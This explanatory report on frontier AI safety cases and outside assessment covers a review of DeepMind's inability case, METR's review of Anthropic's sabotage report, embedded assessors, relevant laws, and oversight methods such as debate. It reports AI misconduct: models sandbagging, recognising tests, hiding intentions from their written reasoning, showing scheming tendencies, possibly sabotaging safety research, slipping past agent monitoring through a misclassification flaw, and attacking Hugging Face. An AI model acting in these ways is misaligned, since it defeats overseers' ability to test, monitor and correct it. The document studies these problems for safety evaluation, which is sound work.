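The evidence was also weaker than the number of tests implied. Nine of the eleven awareness tests involved noticing and changing a setting, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. A model might fail all nine because it gives up easily or uses its tools badly. Of the five stealth tests, they thought two meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim and two counted weakly against it. The fifth added little evidence, because a model that plans badly would fail it whether or not it was good at hiding things.

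The reviewers found this exercise useful because it made them look at the evidence from several angles, but did not find its outputs directly useful. A board that wants a similar exercise could probably skip the scoring and ask which other explanations fit each result.

### The three counter-cases

In their first counter-case, the reviewers argued that DeepMind's tests could not justify its conclusion. Besides the problems above, DeepMind had taken no measures against deliberate underperformance. A model with the awareness being tested might have both the ability and a reason to fail on purpose. The tests also recorded only what the model did, so they could not distinguish an unaware model from one that was aware but did not act on it.

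The reviewers added that testing from the outside cannot show that a system meets the one-in-a-billion failure probability typically required when it could cause severe harm. Aircraft manufacturers face the same limit and also use other kinds of evidence. DeepMind relied almost entirely on tests of behaviour and did not explain why these tests should be enough.

The second counter-case concerned human oversight. DeepMind had not said who would review the model's work, how quickly they could intervene, or who could shut the model down. People who check automated work get tired, trust it too much and ignore frequent alarms. In DeepMind's own test of whether models could mislead decision-makers, the models swayed people's decisions undetected 35 to 56 per cent of the time. If AI models also help to write the monitoring software, the oversight is no longer a fully separate safeguard.

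In the third, the reviewers argued that no test of a product is enough without evidence about the organisation that makes and runs it. They asked that developers control changes, so that results for one version are not used to approve another, and that somebody independent check that the test software works and that the model has not interfered with it. They also asked that the company have people with the authority to stop a release even under commercial pressure, and competent staff who can report problems without fear of blame. British nuclear regulators ask for similar evidence when they assess how a supplier built its software.

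Any company can write policies on all four, and the Nimrod safety case had plenty of procedure behind it. An assessor would have to check what staff did, for example by choosing a recent model update and asking to see the tests they repeated because of it.

### Which findings took expertise in AI

Many of the review's findings required no special knowledge of AI. A careful reader who knew how safety cases work could have noticed that the top claim was broader than the argument, that "severe harm" was undefined, and that nobody had said who would use the model. The reader could also have seen that DeepMind had left its own doubts unresolved without saying how large the remaining risks were or why it accepted them. With some patience for technical papers, the reader could have found that a cited source did not support the claim.

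Citing the CrowdStrike and Knight Capital examples required general knowledge of how large computer systems fail, but a close reading of the test descriptions was enough to notice that nine tests were nearly the same.

The reviewers needed expertise in AI to judge whether the stealth tests measured stealth or something else, such as persuasion or planning. They also needed it to explain how memory and tools might give a model abilities it lacks when tested alone, and what DeepMind could have done to detect underperformance. These findings explain most of the "weak" ratings, so a board without such expertise could have seen that the case was incomplete but could not have judged how far to trust the results.

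Many of the main concerns were apparent after the first individual readings, at least once the reviewers combined their notes. Reviewers with more experience of AI and safety work saw more of them. The reviewers say that with closer contact they might have sent the case back quickly and asked for the missing information before doing more work. A company that wants approval within days can't give outsiders three months, but an afternoon's reading could still show that a document is not ready for a decision.

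### Research paper or release document

It may be unfair to judge DeepMind's paper as a basis for approving a release. The reviewers could not tell whether it had influenced the decision to release Gemini 2.5 Pro or was only research. The model's official summary cites it, but the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* describes the company's approach to misalignment as exploratory and its danger levels as illustrative. The reviewers chose to apply the standards for a release decision, and concluded that the gaps reflected the state of the whole field.

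If the paper was only research, its missing definitions matter much less, and publishing it with its tests was a service to other researchers. But Google DeepMind has kept using the method. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which covers a later model, gives scores of three out of eleven on situational awareness and one out of four on stealth, and concludes that the model had not reached the level of concern. The company still set no explicit rule for accepting risk based on these tests, because the research was at an early stage.

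Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) includes a formal capability level for stealth and situational awareness. Under the framework, a model that reaches none of its capability levels counts as an acceptable risk, because it "should not possess the capabilities" needed to contribute substantially to serious harm. This makes an inability argument part of company policy, so the objections to the 2025 case now apply to a real approval process.

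Under the framework, DeepMind can also accept a model that reaches the misalignment level if safeguards reduce the risk enough, or if the model is very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* describes tests for such tendencies, in which Gemini models misbehaved in about 2 to 3 per cent of simulated situations. These tests measure what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. Tendencies can change with the situation, and the models sometimes recognised that they were being tested.

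### A customer that tried to reuse the case

Companies that build products on someone else's AI model would benefit if they could rely on the developer's safety case. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, using an imaginary company whose robots work beside people in factories and laboratories. The company's chief executive wants to use Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software. Over 12 weeks, members of the research team played the company's safety experts and its decision-maker.

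They started from DeepMind's case and soon found doubts that they could not resolve. Even without those doubts, the case would have suited the robot company poorly, because the company could not accept a single death or a loss above $10 million, while DeepMind's claim concerned only severe harm. A robot that crushed one worker's arm would be a disaster for the company but would not contradict DeepMind's conclusion.

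The team set a limit of one in 10,000 on the chance of unacceptable harm over three months, without explaining where that figure came from. They allotted half of it to human malice and a quarter each to mistakes and scheming, so the limit for scheming was one in 40,000. By the rule for failure-free tests, showing directly that scheming is within this limit, with 95 per cent confidence, would take about 120,000 three-month trials without harm, and DeepMind's 16 tests of ability cannot substitute for them.

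So the team added checks on code before anyone used it and physical limits that the robot's software could not override. They also changed the decision from whether to use the AI model to whether to pay for more safety work. They kept the inability argument as minor support but expected to remove it from the next version. The exercise was fictional, and the new safeguards had no test results. Its lead author also led the review of DeepMind's case, so it does not independently confirm that review. It does show that a customer may be able to make itself safer by limiting the harm a mistake can cause, even if it can't determine what the model is capable of.

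### The charge that AI researchers borrowed only the name

AI researchers often justify safety cases by pointing to their use in nuclear power and aviation. Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, argue more broadly that this justification fails if the researchers leave out the methods those industries use.

Feakins and colleagues mainly criticize the timing of AI safety cases. In established practice, engineers start a safety case when they begin designing a system and update it until they retire the system. Most work on AI safety cases concerns release, when a company tests a finished model and argues that it found nothing too dangerous. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft engines, which are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout the design, not just because the engines passed their tests. An AI company could similarly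 record which dangerous material it removed from the training data, why it chose one training method over another, and how it will respond to problems after release.

They also want companies to keep a log of hazards and name someone who accepts each remaining risk. They question definitions that count only catastrophes, asking whether a model whose goals differ slightly from what its developers intended becomes a hazard only when it might cause billions of dollars in damage. An early record of small failures could warn a company about larger ones.

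Some of Feakins and colleagues' objections are weaker. Clymer and colleagues suggested that reviewers read a "risk case", which argues that a system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues reply that Britain's Ministry of Defence and others considered risk cases and rejected them, and that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases. This shows that the proposal departs from established practice, but not that it is bad. The counter-cases in the DeepMind review served much the same purpose and raised serious doubts. Established practice is also less proven than the critics imply. Ibrahim Habli, one of the three critics, co-wrote the 2020 paper that called the evidence for the value of safety cases poor.

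A defender of cases built on tests could answer that AI companies lack the knowledge that makes design records persuasive in other industries. An engineer can calculate how a thicker fan blade will affect an engine, but nobody can predict with similar confidence how a change in training data will affect an AI model's behaviour, so safety cases have to rely more on tests of the finished model. Feakins and colleagues partly concede this, since they expect many quantitative methods to work poorly on such uncertain systems and note that AI has no industry standards from which to derive detailed safety requirements. As an example of reducing a risk, they cite a training method that, according to OpenAI and Apollo Research, cut scheming from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. Those figures also come from tests, so an approver would still have to ask whether they hold in real use.

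This reply persuasively explains why tests matter so much, but it does not justify the other gaps. Even without understanding how its model works, a company can define the harm it is worried about, track which version it tested, and name the person who accepts each risk.

Feakins and colleagues report that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks the safety case format encourages bad reasoning and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence instead. They reply that a proper safety case is a way to gather evidence about risks throughout development. But companies may not do this work. *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* reports that none of the company frameworks it examined clearly committed the company to producing a high-assurance safety case, and none included a way to enforce such a commitment.

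## Outside assessors in AI companies and the rules they work under

The six people who reviewed DeepMind's safety case worked mainly from a published paper. An assessor who can also read a company's unpublished evidence and question its staff should learn more. In 2025 Anthropic gave this kind of access to METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a California nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI went further and agreed to host embedded assessors, who work inside a company with access to its internal systems and staff.

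### METR's review of a sabotage report

Anthropic argued in a report that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. It defined sabotage as harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. The report covered nine routes to catastrophe, such as a model spoiling safety research or tampering with the data used to train its successors. Anthropic supported its conclusion with three general claims: Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes of independent work, it could not reliably cover its tracks on complex tasks, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that lasted from one conversation to the next.

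According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave the reviewers the full report, including the passages it withheld from the public, and a draft review by its own stress-testing team. It also gave them sample data from its tests of the model's behaviour and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 had not crossed a danger threshold for autonomy.

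METR then sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that its conclusions would depend on, and asked the company to confirm or reject each one with a short explanation. One was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would hide a dangerous ability. Another was that monitoring during training had not caught the model underperforming on purpose. A third was that Anthropic knew of nothing else that a researcher would consider essential. An approver in any field could use this method to make someone answerable for assumptions that would otherwise go unstated.

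To help catch wrong answers, METR also asked Anthropic to let employees read the company's responses, and to let METR interview employees who had not yet seen them. Anthropic called for volunteers on its internal messaging system, and METR could contact them and other staff privately. By the time it published, METR had managed to interview only one employee, whose account broadly matched the company's.

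One of Anthropic's answers to METR turned out to be doubtful. It concerned the reasoning that many AI models write out before they act, which people or other programs can read for signs of trouble. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out without giving them up. Anthropic first replied that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. This is the best evidence that the review was useful, although METR still depended on Anthropic to investigate properly and admit what it found.

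METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. It fully accepted the claim about unreliability, on which it had its own evidence from earlier tests of how long a task Claude models could complete. It mostly agreed with the other two claims. Its main objection was that a model might pursue bad goals by something like instinct, without writing about them. The model might also recognise a test without writing about it, which would make Anthropic's tests of its behaviour less reliable than the company thought. METR also objected that Anthropic had not explained how complex a model's actions would have to be to sabotage safety research or poison training data. The answer depends on the company's precautions, and without any, existing models might be capable of such sabotage.

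These objections did not change METR's overall view, partly because Opus 4's abilities were so limited. That reason will not last as models improve, since a more capable model could pass review despite the same gaps in the evidence and do more harm. The reviewers would then need better tests, and an approver should not treat their agreement about Opus 4 as approval of the method.

An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and six significant problems, and the published version lists nine minor and three significant ones. Anthropic had fixed many of the problems in the meantime. The process therefore improved the report, but anyone who read only the final versions would think too well of the company's first attempt. METR avoided this by publishing both sets of figures.

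Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into each model helped to show that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than its predecessor, but METR could not verify them. Apart from some details of how Opus 4 and 4.1 differed, these estimates were the only information withheld from the public report that METR considered important to its conclusions. METR relied on Anthropic for them, so neither METR nor the public had the underlying evidence. METR confirmed that the public report marked every deletion where it occurred, and it thought the deletions reasonable. Anthropic had the right to review METR's text for confidential information before publication but made no changes.

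### What METR did in 2026

METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, in March 2026, according to METR's list of its work. That month, a METR employee spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing some of the systems that monitor the company's AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. The employee found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about, including one that could make the systems misclassify an agent's activity, so that monitoring was less likely to cover it. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). The paper argues for placing assessors inside companies, and this is one of its better examples because a reader of Anthropic's documents would probably have missed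 the flaw.

METR also tried one procedure on several companies for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Readers cannot check this statement, but it is more useful than an unexplained redaction.

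In May, METR (2026) published a review of the section of Anthropic's February risk report on the danger of AI automating research and development. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers had seen a draft of Anthropic's internal review and five passages missing from the public version of the report, and had received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR updated its opinion to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make and promised another update if the public text differed in a way that mattered, which tied the opinion to a specific version of the report.

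A later assessment showed that an accurate public statement can omit something important. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true speed-up might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. An assessor who checked only whether the public sentence was true would have approved it. METR could criticise it because it had read the private version, but Brinsa complains that the public received METR's verdict without most of the evidence.

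METR's access at OpenAI began after an accident in July, when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research to investigate. They had two days on site at first and six in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They could ask how OpenAI had assembled its data, and they requested and used a fuller set of records. But Charnock and colleagues note that they could not question the model involved or look directly at infrastructure data. The investigators also had far more material than three people could read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents they knew were unreliable.

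### The rules at Anthropic and at OpenAI

In September 2026 the chief executives of both companies promised to let outside assessors in. Anthropic announced in October that six METR employees had company computers, office space, and access to internal tools similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's staff may talk to them much as they would to colleagues, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information, and details of how the company designs model architectures.

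One assumption on METR's 2025 checklist was that the model did not do an unusual amount of hidden computation between written words, because a model that did might be able to plan without leaving a trace. The architecture exception could matter because, without seeing the architecture, METR may have to keep taking Anthropic's word that this assumption holds.

METR is in the top tier of Anthropic's three-tier scheme for outside assessors. Bottom-tier assessors carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Middle-tier assessors receive more information and can publish without approval. Top-tier assessors also get employee-level access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report, places SecureBio, the biosecurity nonprofit that had too little time to test Astra, in the bottom tier. SecureBio is reviewing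 the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic said it would consider giving the nonprofit more access afterwards. Anthropic is also working with the consultancy Accenture and has held early discussions with Hugging Face.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice. Transluce will assess the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's tests may have missed. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, will analyse models during training. ITPro reports that Goodfire will publish some findings but that its "primary audience" is OpenAI's researchers, so its work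 is closer to technical help than to independent assessment.

The terms differ most clearly between METR's arrangement at Anthropic and those of Apollo and Transluce at OpenAI.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks, incidents and company practices | Secret misbehaviour by models, and whether safeguards would detect it | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests |
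| Duration | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 |
| Talking to staff | As with a colleague, except on excluded subjects | Staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved in advance |
| Right to publish | No company veto | Two reports, with limits on using what staff say | Control of its own report, but no results on internal-only models |
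| Redaction | Narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Who chooses the assessor | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves each team member |

Apollo cannot publish something it learned in conversation with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, the terms that Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* allow Apollo to say that OpenAI declined. This rule protects OpenAI from mistaken gossip. But an assessor's best source is often an employee who knows where the problems are, and the rule gives OpenAI some control over how Apollo uses what such employees say.

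Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms in more detail than most. From early December, Transluce has access to a few models, including at least one that only OpenAI's staff use, and to selected tests, records of past training runs and safety case documents. It can request more, and OpenAI can refuse, but Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI supplies the computing power. If the two disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can take the matter to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive the complete report.

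### What readers can infer from a clean report

Publication rules affect how much an outsider can learn even when the assessor finds nothing wrong. As an invented example, suppose a reader thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a model has a serious hidden problem. The assessor would find such a problem 60 per cent of the time and would never report one that did not exist. If the assessor publishes everything, a reader who sees a clean report should be about 71 per cent confident that there is no problem.

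If the company can silently remove half of the bad findings, a clean report would appear 70 per cent of the time even if the problem existed, and the reader's confidence should rise only to about 59 per cent. If the assessor may announce that the company removed something important, a clean report without such an announcement should again raise confidence to 71 per cent. The right to announce such removals can therefore restore much of the lost confidence, provided the assessor uses it.

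METR has this right at Anthropic, and Apollo and Transluce have similar rights at OpenAI. The right doesn't lift the ban that keeps Transluce from publishing results about internal-only models. Transluce will be silent about those models whatever it finds, so its silence should leave the public at even odds. A member of the Safety and Security Committee can judge much better because she will see the findings, and she should probably read that part of the report first.

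In September OpenAI also published seven principles for outside assessors. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), one is that the company should have time to fix problems before findings are published. This is standard practice for security flaws, since early publication would help attackers. It is harder to justify for a finding about whether a model is safe to release, because the company could release the model during the delay.

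### Narrow scopes and small teams

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised assessors "employee-like access", and critics think the company has not kept that promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, points out that none of the four assessors can read the internal messages in which OpenAI's staff discuss their work, and she thinks only two can really talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR story published by Boise State Public Radio, 2026). Transluce itself wrote that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

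OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for such assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with assessors, wrote that they have "deep access" to some of the most sensitive tools and models. These replies are consistent with the critics' account, because a team can have deep access to one part of a company and none to the rest. In that case, a board should rely on the team's findings only for the part it could access.

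At OpenAI, for example, METR sets its own priorities and decides which tests to try within the chosen training run. But METR had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope is narrower. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies. Such a check would have been relevant to employees' warnings earlier in the year that nobody was properly monitoring new models during tests.

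Charnock and colleagues recommend much more. They want assessors to work continuously, publish detailed reports at least every three months, and receive any information they request unless the company gives a specific reason to refuse. They also want assessors to cover, at a minimum, how the company monitors its agents, what it permits those agents to do, and how well its models are aligned. They recommend continuous work mainly because AI companies change their models, tools and permissions so often that a six-week assessment may soon be out of date.

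Anthropic's arrangement comes closer to these recommendations, but it relies on six people. Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He argued that they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and would miss anything they didn't get to. John Strand, who runs another security firm, called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week.

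Krell is right that six people cannot certify the whole company, but they can be useful without reading everything. British nuclear inspectors, for example, sample a safety case and choose the parts that worry them most. One METR employee found several previously unknown weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring in three weeks. However, a small team is much better at finding problems than at ruling them out, and a company that wants to use METR's work to support a claim of safety needs problems to be ruled out.

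### Who chooses and who pays

Both companies choose their assessors. Days before Anthropic's announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outsiders could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. According to CNA, a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic later became more open. The day before the announcement, METR publicly proposed private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about what a company withholds.

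Anthropic adopted some of these ideas. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it also wrote that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate. According to Infobae, they should also be financially and operationally independent of it and free to publish. SecureBio still needs permission to publish, so it does not yet meet the last condition.

Refusing payment, as Transluce does, removes only one source of pressure on an assessor. An assessor's reputation and future research now depend partly on access that only a few companies can provide. If METR might lose its desks at Anthropic over a harsh report, it has some reason to soften the report, even though Anthropic does not pay it. As with the financial test from nuclear practice, an assessor's independence depends on whether the company can punish it for an unwelcome finding. A company could reduce the pressure by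 guaranteeing access for a fixed term that it cannot end early.

Goodfire's independence is less clear. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Declining is some evidence of independence, but OpenAI might still want to buy Goodfire, which gives Goodfire a reason to keep OpenAI's good opinion. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which can deal with ordinary cases of this kind.

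Mother Jones argues that no assessment is truly independent if the company decides much of what the assessors examine and gives each of them different terms. Its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over another matter, so it is not a neutral source, but most of the terms it criticises are public. Apollo and Transluce appear to be technically independent under the usual three-part definition of independence, because they form their own views and can use some of their own methods. They have less managerial independence than METR at Anthropic, because OpenAI controls whom they meet and what they see.

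### The three dismissed researchers

The dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers has made it harder to judge how freely its staff will talk to assessors. The researchers say the dismissals left former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI says the three had broken rules on sensitive information and denies punishing them for raising concerns.

All three had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, and the alleged violation concerned information shared during an outside collaboration on safety, according to Mowshowitz. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in the week he left he had seen outside auditors negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access. He said he asked colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. All three see the November agreements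 as a retreat from that promise and think the terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide things.

OpenAI may have had good grounds for the dismissals, since a company that hosts outsiders needs firm rules about what they may learn. But an employee who knows about a problem will notice that three people lost their jobs over dealings with an outside collaborator. If she is not on the approved list, Apollo also has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with her, so she might reasonably decide to say nothing.

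Anthropic's 2025 arrangement was better designed in this respect because METR could contact employees privately. METR still completed only one interview, so allowing employees to talk does not guarantee that they will. An assessor should publish how many employees it approached, how many agreed, and whether a manager was present.

### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares METR's role to that of resident examiners, whom regulators station inside the largest banks to find risks before they reach the public. The physical arrangements are similar. According to Charnock and colleagues, a bank inspected by the European Central Bank must give inspectors secure offices and read access to the relevant systems. In the United States, some senior examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised.

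American bank examiners have legal powers that METR lacks. They work for the government, and federal law lets them examine all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. A bank cannot send them away, choose which examiners come or put a subject off limits. METR is in Anthropic's offices because Anthropic invited it, and it cannot compel an answer, impose a fine or stop a release.

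Examiners can also check whether a bank holds as much capital as regulators require. There is no agreed limit on how much risk of sabotage an AI company may run, so METR has to argue for its own view of what is acceptable. However, bank examiners' reports are normally confidential, while METR can publish its findings. Outsiders may therefore learn more about Anthropic from METR than about a bank from its examiners.

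Legal powers do not guarantee good supervision either. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved findings from its supervisors. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that the supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses and had not made it act quickly enough to fix the ones they found. Access let the supervisors find problems, but someone still had to make the bank fix them. At Anthropic and OpenAI, that responsibility falls to the company's leadership or board, unless bad publicity or a government forces the company to act.

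### Levels of assurance

A board that receives an outside assessment needs a short way to describe how thorough it was. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Miles Brundage and colleagues, January 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to describe how far an outsider can rely on an audit. A high level does not mean that the company is safe.

At the first level, auditors examine specific systems for a limited time and rely heavily on what the company tells them. An outsider can conclude that competent people looked at the claims and found them plausible, assuming the company was honest. At the second level, auditors see more unpublished information, look at the company's wider practices and take less on trust, so an outsider can be more confident that the company has not overlooked or left out something important. The upper levels add increasingly strong protection against deceit. At the fourth, auditors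 verify claims continuously, using methods that should work even if the company is trying to mislead them. Rival governments would need roughly this level of assurance to check each other's compliance with a treaty.

Brundage and colleagues treat the first level as a starting point for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. METR's 2025 review seems to fit the first level, with a few features of the second, since METR tested the company's answers with questions and an interview but could not verify the computing estimates. METR's current position at Anthropic may reach the second level. Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI probably will not, because Transluce examines only one part of the company's safety work.

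None of these arrangements would reliably catch a company that lied consistently. That matters less if the main danger is honest overconfidence, which is roughly what METR found in Anthropic's first answer about training pressure. It is a serious weakness when a company has billions of dollars at stake in a release and knows of a reason to stop.

### What the law requires

Most of these arrangements are voluntary. The European Union has gone furthest on outside testing. Companies that sign the safety chapter of its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their most capable models. Signing is optional, but the AI Act behind the Code is binding, so companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply. The Code allows exceptions to external testing, such as when a model is similar to one already shown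 to be safe or when a company has searched for a qualified evaluator and not found one. It does not require companies to let evaluators work inside the company.

American states mostly regulate what companies disclose. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to send the state summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of AI. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also relies mainly on published safety plans and incident reports. Neither law requires a company to host an embedded assessor.

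Illinois' SB 315 has a stronger provision. As Charnock and colleagues quote it, large developers must "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance" with the relevant section. The auditor checks whether the company has met the law's requirements, which include publishing a framework that describes how it uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risk. A company with a clear but undemanding framework might pass easily. The company also picks and hires the auditor, as companies do for their financial accounts.

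In September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which, according to Anthropic, they pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI cites the accord as one reason for its four agreements. Anthropic's terms differ from OpenAI's, yet both companies can say they have kept the pledge, which shows how much a pledge of this kind leaves open.

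One practical argument for replacing the pledge with a law is that a company that lets assessors in takes on risks that a more secretive rival avoids. The assessors may find something embarrassing, and a court may order them to hand over their notes. Charnock and colleagues mention a case in which a court made the bank Capital One produce a consultant's report on how hackers had breached its systems. They worry that while assessments stay voluntary, such risks will discourage companies from taking part or from granting much access. Requiring every large developer to admit assessors would remove the advantage of refusing.

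In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined legislation that would make risk assessments mandatory, provide for outside testing and for evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. The power to block training would give an assessor's findings a force they now lack, because an official could act on a warning that a company had ignored.

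## Using AI systems to help reviewers judge

The outsiders who investigated the attack on Hugging Face left much of the analysis to AI agents. Other reviewers will probably do the same, because AI models can produce work faster than people can check it. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the general problem of how people can supervise systems that may outperform them at the task. Most proposed solutions give the reviewer an AI assistant.

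Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) reported an encouraging early experiment in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. They gave people difficult tasks and an unreliable chat assistant. The people did substantially better with the assistant than on their own, and also better than the assistant alone.

### Critique, decomposition and debate

The simplest kind of help is critique, in which one model looks for faults in another's work. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites earlier studies in which AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics sometimes invented problems. Another kind is decomposition, in which a model splits a claim into parts small enough for a person to check, much as a safety case does.

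Debate combines the two. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two equally capable models argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge, who may be a person or another model. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that has written a long, complex change to a program. Its opponent claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first model traces the calculation to defend it, and the opponent objects to a single step that relies on a software library. The first model cites the library's documentation. The opponent replies that the company runs a different version from the one documented, so the judge now only has to look up a version number.

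Such a debate follows one path through all the arguments that the two sides could have made. The hope is that good debaters foresee where each path would lead, so that the result on one path indicates who would have won on the others. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) calculates that a judge would in theory need to inspect only a very small part of a debate's transcript, even for complex problems.

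The board member's single report is closer to what researchers call consultancy, in which one model argues its case to a judge who can ask questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) analyses a person checking one model's claims. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. If these rates were 10 and 5 per cent, to use invented figures, a false claim would survive one check at most 15 per cent of the time, and three independent checks at most about 0.3 per cent of the time. But somebody has to measure both rates, and the checks may not be independent if they share a weakness.

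### When nobody can find the flaw

Debate works only if a false claim is harder to defend than a true one. This may not hold if the judge can't recognise a flaw when the opponent points it out, or if she responds more to style than to substance. It also fails if the flaw is too hard for anyone to find.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the last problem with a very large number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime but does not reveal its factors, which could take impractically long to find. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime. It divides all the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that each contains no factor. Its opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false but cannot tell which, so it probably disputes the wrong range and loses. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and it also arose in earlier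 debate experiments with people.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a remedy in which one model, the prover, splits the claim into sub-claims, and the other, the estimator, only has to estimate how likely each one is to be true. The prover earns a reward for identifying a wrong estimate and whether it is too high or too low. Suppose one of 100 sub-claims is false and neither model can identify which. The estimator can give each a 1 per cent chance of being false. Whichever sub-claim the prover disputes is probably true, so the estimate is off by only one percentage point and the prover earns almost no reward.

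The drawback is that an honest prover can also lose if its conclusion is too sensitive to errors in its sub-claims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number ρ. If each sub-claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing. Their example is the claim that most studies of a drug support it, when two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. If a claim needs all 20 of its sub-claims to be true, ρ is 20.

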